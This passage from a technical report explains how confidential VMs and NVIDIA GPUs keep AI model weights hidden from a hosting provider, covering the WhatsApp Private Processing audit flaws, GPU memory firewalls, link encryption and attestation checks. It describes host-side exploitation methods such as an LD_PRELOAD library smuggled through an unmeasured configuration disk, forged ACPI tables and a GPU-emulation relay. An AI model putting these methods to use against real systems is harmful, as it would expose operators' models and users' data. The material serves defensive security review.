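4. Measure the guest's operating system image and configuration data independently, and compare the results.

The first three steps establish that Cohere applied the policy it published. The customer connects the numbers to software only in the last step, and must then examine that software to find out what it does.

### What the software must do to keep the weights hidden

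Someone has to read the identified code to check how it handles the weights. Even if plaintext weights stay on private pages, software inside the VM can send a copy of those pages elsewhere.

When memory runs short, Linux can swap pages to a disk, and in a VM the host provides that disk. The kernel reads each page as plaintext before writing it out, so the processor's memory encryption doesn't protect the copy. The image should either have no swap space or encrypt it with a key that stays inside the VM. A crash dump carries more risk because it can contain most of the VM's memory at once. The reviewer should check that the kernel and the inference server either write no dumps or encrypt them for someone other than the host.

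Operators need some logs. NVIDIA's design gives them error types, request numbers and policy versions, but no prompts, responses, keys or model data. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* has sections on structured and unstructured logs, remote diagnostics and exported metrics. A reviewer has to trace each of these channels, since malicious code could use any of them to send weights out. A rate limit helps because copying 140 GB of weights at 1 MB per second would take about 39 hours.

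The image should also allow no remote shell, including shells opened with kubectl exec. NVIDIA calls for blocking administration ports on the inference endpoint. Hess and colleagues found that Meta had disabled automatic login on the serial console, a text connection between the VM and the host, in WhatsApp's production images. In a Kata deployment, the container policy must forbid new interactive sessions as well as unknown images.

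Finally, the software must not accept unmeasured configuration that can change any of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs. This leaves less code to review and fewer programs that could respond to a dangerous setting.

### Unmeasured inputs in WhatsApp's Private Processing

The two audits of WhatsApp's service show how an approved image can be insecure when the host supplies its inputs. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its review in February 2025 and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21 issues. The service protects users' messages, but code that can read them inside the VM could usually read decrypted weights too.

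One of the high-severity flaws involved an unmeasured disk of configuration files that the host attached at launch. One of the files set environment variables for a service in the VM (these are named settings that Linux passes to a program). An attacker could add LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library into the program. The attacker could put the library on the same disk and name it evil.json, and a startup script would copy it into the VM because the name matched the pattern for transparency proofs. The library would then run with full privileges, and the attestation report would still be valid.

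Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. An attacker can no longer name a library by its path, because a path contains slashes.

Another high-severity flaw involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. In a VM, the hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. Hess and colleagues wrote a table that defined a fake device with a startup routine that wrote a test value to a chosen address in the guest's memory. They read the value back from inside the VM. A hostile host could use the same method to read and write the guest's memory without changing the launch measurement, because the measurement doesn't cover these tables.

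Meta replaced the VM's bootloader with one based on Stage0, firmware from the open-source Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the expected digest of the tables, and the bootloader checks the host's tables against that digest. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that tampering changes the attestation measurement. But the fix review suggests that the bootloader's comparison fails if the host changes only the tables, and that the measurement changes if the host also changes the expected digest.

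The repair for the ACPI tables is stronger than the one for the environment file, because Meta needs to know only which tables are correct. Meta still doesn't measure the environment file, so the file is safe only if the validation rules exclude every dangerous value. Measuring an input is therefore preferable when its contents are known in advance, and validation is for values that have to vary between machines.

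Other host inputs also caused security problems. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the VM would set up network interfaces it didn't need if the hypervisor offered them, which could have let private data out. Hess and colleagues found unnecessary input and output ports through which the hypervisor could attack device drivers. Meta fixed both problems, the second with a list of permitted ports.

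A failed check must also stop the launch. WhatsApp's VMs compared files such as model weights and prompts with entries in the transparency log. When Hess and colleagues altered a file, the checking service reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta added the missing dependency between the two services, and the altered file now prevents startup. Tests with only correct files would have missed this flaw. Trail of Bits recommends negative tests, which deliberately give a system bad inputs to confirm that it rejects them.

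### Showing which model is answering

Approved software can run more than one model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that receives the model's weights and architecture as encrypted data. The VM image then contains no secrets and rarely needs to change. But two VMs with the same image and different models can have identical measurements, so an operator could substitute a smaller, cheaper model and still pass attestation.

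The model name returned with a response doesn't prove which model produced it. Prem's software can return a model ID with each response, but one of its interfaces just repeats the name the customer requested. Prem warns against substituting either the ID or the repeated name for information about the model's assurance.

To identify the model, measured software has to hash the model files and link the digest to the attestation evidence. The owner can put the expected digest in the measured configuration, and the loader then refuses files with a different digest. Alternatively, the loader can record the files' digest in a runtime register before it starts the model. This lets one image serve several models. In an SEV-SNP VM without a virtual TPM, the loader can instead include the digest in the hash that it puts in the report data.

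The loader must hash the same copy of the files that it uses. If it hashes them on the host's disk and then reads them again, the host can replace them in between. The loader can avoid this by copying the files to private memory before hashing them, or by using dm-verity to check each block when reading it.

The digest also has to cover the tokenizer (which divides text into units for the model), the system prompt and any adapters (small sets of extra weights), because these affect the answers as well as the main weights. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a system in which an AI model helps a public agency score applications. The system would produce a signed record that links a measurement of the model and scoring rubric to hashes of the application and to the resulting evaluation. The record would let an auditor confirm,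 without seeing the model or rubric, that the agency used the ones it declared, but not that the score was fair.

File names matter too, as Hess and colleagues showed with WhatsApp's prompts and weights. Meta's method hashed the contents of each file, put the hashes in the alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed the result. The names themselves were not part of the input. The following two directories therefore have the same digest:

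| Position | Original directory | Altered directory | Contents of both files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summarize_long_conversations.json | ignored.json | Long prompt |
| 2 | summarize_short_conversations.json | summarize_long_conversations.json | Short prompt |

The altered directory makes the service use the short prompt for long conversations. An attacker could likewise publish a harmless-looking extra file and later rename it so that the server loads it as the model. Packaging the directory as a single archive before hashing would fix this, because the hash would then cover the file names.

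The audit's summary lists the problem as resolved, but its detailed fix review lists it as unresolved. Meta replied that these files can't introduce unmeasured code. That addresses the risk of someone taking over the VM, but it doesn't establish which model or prompt is in use.

The model's owner can identify it more easily by encrypting each model under a separate key with a cipher that detects tampering. The host then can't produce another file that decrypts correctly, but the loader must also refuse unencrypted models. A user who doesn't hold the key still needs the model's digest.

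If the model's weights are public, the user can download them and calculate the digest for comparison. Otherwise, the user can check only that the model is the same as yesterday's, or the same as one that an auditor tested. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

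### When the model owner keeps its code secret

If the inference code is secret, a user can still check that the hardware is genuine and that debugging is off. With a transparency log, the user can also check that the owner has publicly listed the running image. If an auditor has signed a statement naming the measurement, the user can check that the running image is the audited one. None of these checks shows what the program does with a prompt after decrypting it.

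Meta planned to publish the VM images for WhatsApp's service as binaries, which researchers can reverse-engineer, but it shares the model weights only with reviewers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in the parts that aren't open source. They recommend open code and reproducible builds for the whole service.

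Model owners may have less reason than they think to keep a generic loader secret, because it contains no weights. They can publish it or share its source with the party that hosts it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose. But if a secret architecture arrives as executable code inside the encrypted model package, the user has to trust code that the image's measurement doesn't cover.

Even a file of weights can contain code. WhatsApp's servers originally loaded weights from pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when loaded. Meta has since moved to vLLM, an open-source inference program. Hess and colleagues say vLLM doesn't load pickle files.

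A format that can't contain executable code, such as safetensors, lets a model's owner keep the weights secret while publishing the whole program that uses them. That program has to include code for the model's architecture. An owner that won't reveal the architecture can offer users only an auditor's statement, which has to cover the hidden code as well as the image.

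## How the GPU's memory and links are closed to the host

After the software in the confidential VM decrypts the weights, it sends them to a GPU, which has its own memory, firmware and outside connections. The C-bit, the shared bit and vTOM have no effect there. NVIDIA therefore built a second boundary inside the GPU, and the VM and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other.

### The compute protected region

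In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU splits its memory into two address ranges. Most of it becomes the compute protected region (CPR), which holds the weights, the key-value cache and the code the GPU is running. A small part stays open to the host and other devices.

The CPR resembles vTOM in that the hardware handles a memory access according to its address, but the CPR's boundary determines who can access the data rather than whether the processor encrypts them. A PCIe firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the whole region and from most of the registers that control the GPU. Another firewall stops other GPUs from reaching the region over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

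These firewalls stop access from outside, but they don't stop a program on the GPU from copying weights into the open part of memory, where the host could read them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU prevents this. Once a compute engine, the part that does the matrix multiplication, has used memory inside the CPR, the hardware blocks any attempt it makes to use memory outside and raises a fault. Copy engines, which move data in and out of the CPR, can use both ranges, but their hardware encrypts whatever they take out.

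NVIDIA adapted this rule from a feature for protecting films. Its earlier GPUs kept decoded video frames in a protected range of memory. Any engine that read from that range, except the display engine, would fault if it tried to write anywhere else.

The rule applies only inside the GPU, so software in the VM can still fetch the weights back, decrypt them and write them to a shared page.

A security controller in the GPU, called SEC2, appears to set up the CPR and switch on confidential mode. The mode setting is stored in a small memory chip on the card. The host can change it, but the change takes effect only when the GPU resets. During the reset, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before anything outside can read that memory again. Turning off confidential mode while a model is running therefore erases the weights before the host can read them. However, the host can also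 start the GPU with the mode already off, so the verifier needs signed evidence of the mode from the GPU.

Besides PCIe, the host can access a server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets technicians administer the machine remotely. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA blocks every path from this controller to customer data and leaves only basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables the JTAG debugging port and the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so a GPU in that mode shouldn't receive a production model.

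### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

The H100 keeps data in its memory unencrypted, behind a firewall. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, where NVIDIA considers them safe from common probing tools. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU read it at full speed. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package, because such attacks are difficult and would probably damage the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude "sophisticated physical attacks".

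In Nertney and Mandakolathur's account of the data flow, the GPU decrypts data as it brings them into protected memory, before processing them, so the encryption covers the transfer to the GPU. Other NVIDIA descriptions can suggest that data stay encrypted during processing. On its product page, NVIDIA says that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution" and lists the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, among the supported platforms. Nertney and Mandakolathur also mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories".

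For Blackwell, the next generation, whether the GPU encrypts its memory traffic seems to depend on the product. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) describes confidential mode on the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition in almost the same words, but adds for the RTX PRO 6000 that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory chips. That difference makes sense, since wires outside the package are easier to probe.

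*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that weights stay encrypted in the B200's memory too. The paper is weak evidence for this because Asad and Grunseid measured performance and took the security guarantees as given. NVIDIA's white paper and release notes do not support the claim.

| GPU | NVIDIA's account of its memory | What an owner should assume |
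|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | The GPU decrypts data on arrival and blocks outside access | Plaintext |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted transfers to and from the GPU, with no claim that the memory holds ciphertext | Plaintext |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Confidential mode with encrypted NVLink, with no claim that the memory holds ciphertext | Plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | The GPU encrypts traffic with its external memory | Ciphertext on the memory chips |
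| Rubin | Protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states" | Unclear |

The release notes don't specify the RTX PRO 6000's memory cipher or whether it detects tampering. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, "protection" could mean encryption or access blocking. In its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA promises to keep data secure across the processor, the GPU and NVLink, but doesn't specify which method protects the memory.

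A policy that requires encrypted GPU memory should therefore name the products it accepts, since "NVIDIA Confidential Computing" covers products with and without it. The distinction matters less if the owner worries only about hostile software, because in either case the host can't read the CPR over its ordinary connections.

### A weight matrix crosses PCIe

One weight matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model might have 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. At 2 bytes per weight, it takes up about 117 MB. The matrix starts on private pages in the VM and has to reach the CPR through hardware that the host controls.

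1. The driver in the VM opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends the other a public value, and both then compute the same secret. The host can relay and record these messages without being able to compute the secret.
2. Both sides derive separate session keys from that secret. On an H100 there are 44: six for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight logical copy engines has different keys for each direction, and separate sets for the kernel and for ordinary programs.
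3. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, encrypts a piece of the matrix with one copy engine's host-to-device key. It writes the ciphertext and an authentication tag to the bounce buffer, on shared pages.
4. The copy engine fetches the piece across PCIe. It can read the bounce buffer but not the private pages, because the processor blocks devices from those.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes the plaintext into the CPR.

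When Asad and Grunseid copied data from a B200 to a VM, the software decrypted about 517 KB at a time. If the driver uses 512 KiB pieces here, it repeats steps 3 to 5 for each of the 224 pieces.

The cipher, AES-256-GCM, also needs an initialisation vector, a 96-bit value that must differ for every message under the same key. NVIDIA uses a counter for this, which also prevents replay. Suppose the host saves the seventh piece and puts it back in the buffer in place of the eighth. The GPU uses its own count, which is now at eight, rather than a value from the message, so the tag doesn't match and the transfer fails. The same check detects a missing piece or two pieces in the wrong order.

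If the two sides reused a counter value with the same key, an attacker could learn how the two messages differ. A long-running server must therefore replace its keys before the counter runs out. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software does this automatically. But according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the software could not yet replace keys on either Blackwell product or in the H100's eight-GPU mode. In that mode, when the counter runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes, and only restarting the VM creates new keys.

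Even before the counter runs out, heavy use of one key gradually weakens the cipher's guarantees. When NVIDIA (2024) released the H100's confidential mode, it promised confidentiality only up to the limits of the US standard for AES-GCM. An owner who plans to serve a model for months should check whether the deployed version replaces keys, and schedule restarts if it doesn't.

Step 3 is the hardest to confirm independently, because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the CUDA components involved. Gu and colleagues replaced the encryption library that CUDA calls with a version that recorded each call. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engine keys, but describe the rest of the route for weights as "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid tested the opposite direction. They copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the VM and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the library's decryption function, about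 what one would expect if CUDA encrypts all bulk data.

### What the host can still see

In a 2026 MLSys paper, Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University tested how well the H100 closes these routes. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs, and they assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential VM. They repeated the work with two guest systems and with versions 550 and 570 of NVIDIA's driver.

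Researchers first tested the GPU's control registers, which the host reaches through a 16 MB window called BAR0. Their program read the whole window 4 bytes at a time, for a total of about 4.2 million fields. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned nonzero values. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and the remaining 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values.

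Some registers have to stay open so that the operator can manage the GPU. For example, an operator changes the confidential mode setting through BAR0. But NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the registers do, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the 1,042 is dangerous. The program only read the registers, so its results don't show whether the host can write to them. A zero could also mean either that a register is protected or that there is no register at that address. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the open registers are for.

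The team then examined the traffic through shared memory and found six routes between the VM and the GPU, each with its own format and keys.

| Route | What it carries | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's management commands and the replies | Encrypted contents, but plaintext queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
| Memory transfers by the GSP | The driver's reads and writes of GPU memory | Encrypted contents, but timing that can reveal the size of a transfer |
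| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Encrypted reports, but a visible pointer that moves when the GPU logs a fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that manage memory shared by programs in the VM and on the GPU | Mostly encrypted, but with plaintext queue pointers and completion signals in the channel that sets it up |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to wipe memory that a program has freed | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
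| CUDA | Weights, prompts, GPU code and instructions for running it | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Gu and colleagues could establish least about the last of these routes, which carries the weights. Their findings on the other five concern metadata and coordination signals, and they did not recover any weights or prompts from those routes.

A host could use the first route to find the metadata. The driver and the GSP exchange commands through queues in shared memory, and a table lists the physical address of every page in those queues. The table's first entry is its own address. A host can therefore search memory one page at a time for a page whose first 8 bytes equal that page's own address, and follow the table to the queues.

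The queues' plaintext headers show the host which command is active. When a command takes up several queue elements, its length reveals its type with high accuracy. The host can also change the read and write positions, which could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but the encryption prevents the host from writing new ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that changing the positions may partly undermine the integrity of the computation, and recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers too.

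Two other routes are weak because of the hardware. SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends back to the driver are unprotected. The host could forge the signal that SEC2 has finished wiping some memory, and the driver might then reuse that memory while it still holds old data. This probably matters less for secrecy from the host than it first appears, because the old data would still be inside the CPR and the GPU wipes everything again when it resets.

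SEC2's limits also explain why unified virtual memory has a complicated startup. The driver first sends SEC2 signed but unencrypted commands that set up 16 pairs of protected channels, whose queues are inside the CPR. Later commands travel encrypted through those channels, and the GPU decrypts each one inside the CPR before running it. If the host redirects SEC2 to a false command during the first stage, the attack should fail because the signature won't match.

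The study's results may not describe a current machine. The H100s in the test ran firmware 96.00.61, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes require at least 96.00.D9. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. No attestation report lists which parts of a queue the driver encrypts, so a verifier has to know the driver and firmware versions and what NVIDIA changed in them.

### Links between GPUs

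The 70-billion-parameter model from the vTOM example has 140 GB of weights, too much for an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so the operator has to split it across several GPUs. For each token, the GPUs exchange intermediate results, derived from users' prompts, many times over NVLink. If the software copies weights from one GPU to another, they cross NVLink too.

Hopper's first confidential mode avoids the problem by allowing only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added protected PCIe mode, in which one VM receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The VM still encrypts its traffic with each GPU, but the GPUs send data to each other in plaintext.

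One VM has all the GPUs and switches, so no other customer's GPU is on the same links. Someone with physical access could still tap the links. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms this and calls the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", but it also lists some obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so analysers for it may be hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

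These obstacles may be enough to deter a dishonest technician, but they are less reassuring against a state-backed group that wants a valuable model and can pay for custom equipment. An owner worried about such a group should not accept protected PCIe mode unless it trusts the data centre's physical security.

To encrypt this traffic without special link hardware, the sending GPU would encrypt the data into the small open part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy the ciphertext and decrypt it into its own CPR. Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink itself. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near the link's full speed.

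The hardware was available before the software that could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month still limited each VM to one Blackwell GPU. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists both the B200 and the B300 as supporting the mode.

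| Configuration | GPUs in one VM or protected domain | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | None; a firewall blocks other GPUs |
| Hopper, protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted by the link hardware |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in one rack | NVIDIA claims protection across NVLink |

When there are several GPUs, the verifier has to check the whole group. A single GPU outside confidential mode could leak its share of the model, and genuine evidence from the others would not reveal that. In protected PCIe mode, the switches handle plaintext, so they are part of the trusted computing base. NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode measures the configurations of both the switches and the GPUs.

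### Direct access to the VM's private memory

Encrypting data in software takes time. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference and 30 to 40% for some standard software setups, while NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1 to 7.5% on B300s. Much of the loss comes from sending commands to the GPU, so software that sends many small commands slows down the most.

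Newer processors and GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by letting the GPU read the VM's private memory directly. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Both combine SPDM with two other standards, IDE and TDISP. Under IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), the hardware at each end of a PCIe link encrypts the traffic and detects changes to it. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a confidential VM accepts a device and later gives it up.

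Gu and colleagues outline how a GPU joins a VM this way:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the VM and starts the attestation process. It carries messages for a trusted component inside the GPU, the device security manager.
2. A trusted component on the processor's side, the TEE security manager, checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policy.
3. It passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
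4. If the VM accepts, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory. On Intel machines, a marker called the T-bit identifies its PCIe packets as trusted.

The processor still has to confine the GPU to the right VM. It does this with the IOMMU, the unit that translates memory addresses for devices. On Intel machines, the TDX module manages the translations to private memory and the IOMMU enforces them. On AMD machines, the IOMMU keeps a Secure Device Table, which records each device's security attributes.

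With direct access, the GPU could fetch the 117 MB matrix from the VM's private pages. The link hardware would encrypt it on the way, so software would no longer have to encrypt it in 224 pieces. Developers also wouldn't need to decide which data to protect. The queue headers that Gu and colleagues found in plaintext could move to private memory, where the host can't read them.

Few deployments can use direct access yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it on Blackwell as an available alternative in one place and as a future option in another. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still supported only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Asad and Grunseid's B200s still used them with version 595 in June 2026. An owner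 should therefore assume that a machine uses bounce buffers unless there is specific evidence that it doesn't.

When direct access does arrive, the verifier will have to check several things that don't matter with a bounce buffer:

- Which device the VM accepted. This happens after launch, so the launch measurement can't show it. The verifier needs either separate signed evidence or a review of the guest code that makes the decision.
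- Whether link encryption is on for the whole route. If there is a PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU, it must be able to pass encrypted packets through.
- Whether the GPU is still in the state that the VM accepted. After a reset or a firmware change, the guest should stop trusting the GPU until it has checked it again.
- Which private pages the GPU can reach. The guest may not need to give it access to all of them.

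Direct access to the VM's private memory also makes a flaw in the GPU's firmware more dangerous. With a bounce buffer, a compromised GPU can read the weights and prompts that the VM sends it, but not the rest of the VM's memory. With direct access, it could also read any other private page open to it, including one that holds the key to the encrypted weights. A verifier that accepts slightly old GPU firmware today may need to require a newer minimum version before it allows direct access.

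## Checking the GPU's attestation report

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, so the GPU signs its own report. The verifier checks this report in much the same way as the processor's, but NVIDIA's firmware is closed-source, and a valid GPU report doesn't show which VM the GPU is attached to.

### From the attestation key to NVIDIA's root

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU. The GPU signs its reports with a separate key pair, the attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this pair by mixing the burned-in secret with measurements of its early firmware. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key, much as AMD's VCEK depends on the firmware version.

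Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The attestation report |
| Device identity | The GPU | The attestation certificate |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | The device identity certificate |
| Model | NVIDIA's driver | The provisioner certificate |
| Root | NVIDIA's driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | The model certificate and itself |

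The verifier discards the root certificate supplied by the driver because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching certificate chain. If the verifier runs in the same VM, a compromised driver could also alter the verifier, since the driver is part of the VM's kernel. The owner therefore first needs to identify the driver using the processor's report.

The verifier then checks with NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. Each query contains a nonce, so the host can't replay an answer from before a revocation. In a sample token that Intel (2026) published for its Trust Authority service, the GPU's certificates expire at the end of the year 9999. With an expiry date that distant, revocation is the only practical way to stop verifiers from trusting a GPU whose key has leaked.

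NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier can return, describes a separate field for warning that NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold. A hold is a kind of revocation that is normally temporary, but a key broker should refuse a certificate on hold as it would any other revoked certificate.

The attestation certificate also contains a firmware identifier, which has to match the one in the report. In version 2 of NVIDIA's claims, a single result covered both this match and the state of the certificates. Version 3 has a separate result for each, so someone updating an old policy could keep the certificate check and omit the firmware check. The overall result presumably depends on both, but NVIDIA doesn't specify how the service calculates it.

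### The nonce, the signature and the 64 records

After validating the certificate chain, the verifier requests the report with a nonce, checks that the report contains the same nonce, and verifies the report's signature with the attestation certificate. The relying party should choose the nonce. In the GPU-only mode of Intel's Python client, the client generates it, so a remote owner learns only that the report passed the client's freshness check.

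The report has 64 measurement records, each with a format code, a size and a hash. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card). The verifier uses these identifiers to download two signed lists of expected values, which NVIDIA calls reference integrity manifests. The driver and the VBIOS have separate lists because NVIDIA releases them separately. The driver package also contains firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at startup, so a new driver changes the firmware that runs on the GPU.

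Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier completes with another local root. It then checks the manifest's format, signature and version. The two manifests must not both contain an active value for the same record, since it would be unclear which one applies. The verifier then compares the records with the allowed values and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

A match shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released under those version numbers. Most of the firmware is closed, so an owner can't rebuild it from source and has to rely on NVIDIA's signature alone.

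A policy should require the comparison result to be exactly "success". NVIDIA lists the possible values in version 3 as "success" and "fail", but a failing GPU in Intel's sample has the value "comparison-fail". A rule that rejected only "fail" would accept that GPU.

### Confidential mode, debugging and old firmware

NVIDIA's list of claims has no entry for confidential mode. The closest claim, an architecture check, is not a substitute, because NVIDIA describes it as confirming that the GPU is Ampere or Hopper, and full confidential mode began with Hopper. The description is also out of date, since the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass the check.

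The verifier has to infer that the GPU is in confidential mode from a match between its measurements and the expected values. NVIDIA can't measure every register, so it measures selected ones that show whether the GPU completed its confidential setup. Software in the VM can also query the mode directly, and Google Cloud tells its users to do so with NVIDIA's command-line tool. The result is unsigned, so a remote owner can rely on it only after identifying the software that made the query.

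Two other claims show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. CC-DevTools mode would probably appear in the debug claim. An owner can confirm this by putting a test GPU into that mode and checking that the policy rejects it. The sample policies in Intel's guide check secure boot but not the debug state. Intel presents most of them as fragments to combine, so an owner who copies them has to add a rule that checks the debug state.

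The policy must also set minimum versions, because an old release with flaws can still match its own manifest. The host can install a different VBIOS on the card. Secure boot prevents it from installing unsigned firmware but may not prevent a downgrade to an older signed version.

The right minimum VBIOS version depends on the product. In its 2025 release notes, NVIDIA requires 96.00.D9 for the H100 and H200 but only 96.00.5E for the H800. A single minimum for all Hopper GPUs would be too strict for some or too lax for others. The hardware model claim may not identify the product, since in Intel's sample it contains the chip name GB100 instead of a product name such as B200.

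### NVIDIA's service or a local verifier

An owner can leave these checks to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs in NVIDIA's cloud and returns a signed token. The owner can also run NVIDIA's open-source verifier in the confidential VM. A third option is Intel Trust Authority, for which Intel runs its own copy of the verifier. Intel calls this copy "local", but it is local to Intel's service, not to the customer's VM.

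| | NRAS | Verifier in the VM | Intel's copy of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the owner trusts to check the GPU | NVIDIA's service and its signing key | The measured software in the VM | Intel's service and its signing key |
| What outsiders learn | NVIDIA receives the GPU's report and certificates | NVIDIA sees the revocation queries and manifest requests | Intel receives the evidence from both devices; NVIDIA sees the queries and requests |
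| What stops if NVIDIA's services are down | All new checks | Revocation queries and manifest downloads | The same |

None of these arrangements sends NVIDIA any weights or prompts, but NRAS lets NVIDIA see which GPU a customer is using, with which firmware, and when. A verifier in the VM still reveals some of this, because a revocation query identifies the certificate and a manifest request identifies the firmware version.

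NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the company's own attestation service, NRAS, as the most secure option. This is reasonable for an owner who can't tell whether the verifier in a VM is genuine. NRAS offers less of an advantage to an owner who has already checked the VM's measurements, because software in the VM collects the evidence even when NRAS appraises it. The owner trusts NVIDIA in every arrangement, since NVIDIA makes the GPU and signs the manifests.

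Intel warns that if NRAS is down or slow, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. Customers who don't supply an NRAS access key get no guarantee of availability, and NVIDIA may limit their requests.

Intel's copy of the verifier doesn't call NRAS but still needs manifests and revocation answers from NVIDIA. An operator could store the manifests in advance, because they are signed and belong to fixed versions, but not revocation answers that have to contain a new nonce.

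An outage of the revocation service doesn't affect a VM that already has the weights, but a VM that restarts during the outage can't obtain the key again until the service returns. The broker should still refuse to release the key without a revocation check. Otherwise, a host that can block the VM's network traffic could simulate an outage to get a revoked GPU accepted. The operator should keep enough verified machines running to maintain capacity during an outage.

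NVIDIA's attestation software lets environment variables replace the addresses of NRAS, the revocation service and the manifest store, so these addresses also need protection. WhatsApp's auditors got into its VMs through an unmeasured file of environment variables. With NVIDIA's software, the signatures should stop a false server from approving a bad GPU if the software checks them against keys in the measured image, but measuring the variables too is still safer.

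### A genuine GPU attached to a different VM

A confidential VM and an H100 can each return a valid report containing the owner's nonce even if the VM is using something other than that H100.

NVIDIA's software allows several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU. A hostile host could give the owner's VM a program that emulates a GPU, and attach the real H100 to a second VM that the host controls. When the owner's VM requests a report, the emulator passes the nonce to the second VM, which gets a genuine report from the H100 for the emulator to return. The VM's report and the GPU's report are then both authentic and fresh. If the owner's VM encrypts the weights for the emulated GPU, the host can decrypt them.

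The SPDM session between the driver and the H100 can prevent this. In the Diffie-Hellman exchange, the H100 signs the messages, including both sides' public values, with a key that NVIDIA has certified. If the host replaces the H100's public value with its own, it needs a signature that only the H100 can make, and the H100 signs only a value it generated as its own public value. If the host passes on the H100's value and signature unchanged, it can't compute the shared secret and has only connected the VM to a real GPU.

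This works only if the driver checks the signature and certificates, and if the same GPU signed both the exchange and the report. A remote owner can't observe either check, so it has to establish them through the VM's software:

1. The processor's report identifies the guest image, including the driver and the program that verifies the GPU.
2. The driver opens a session with the attached device and authenticates it.
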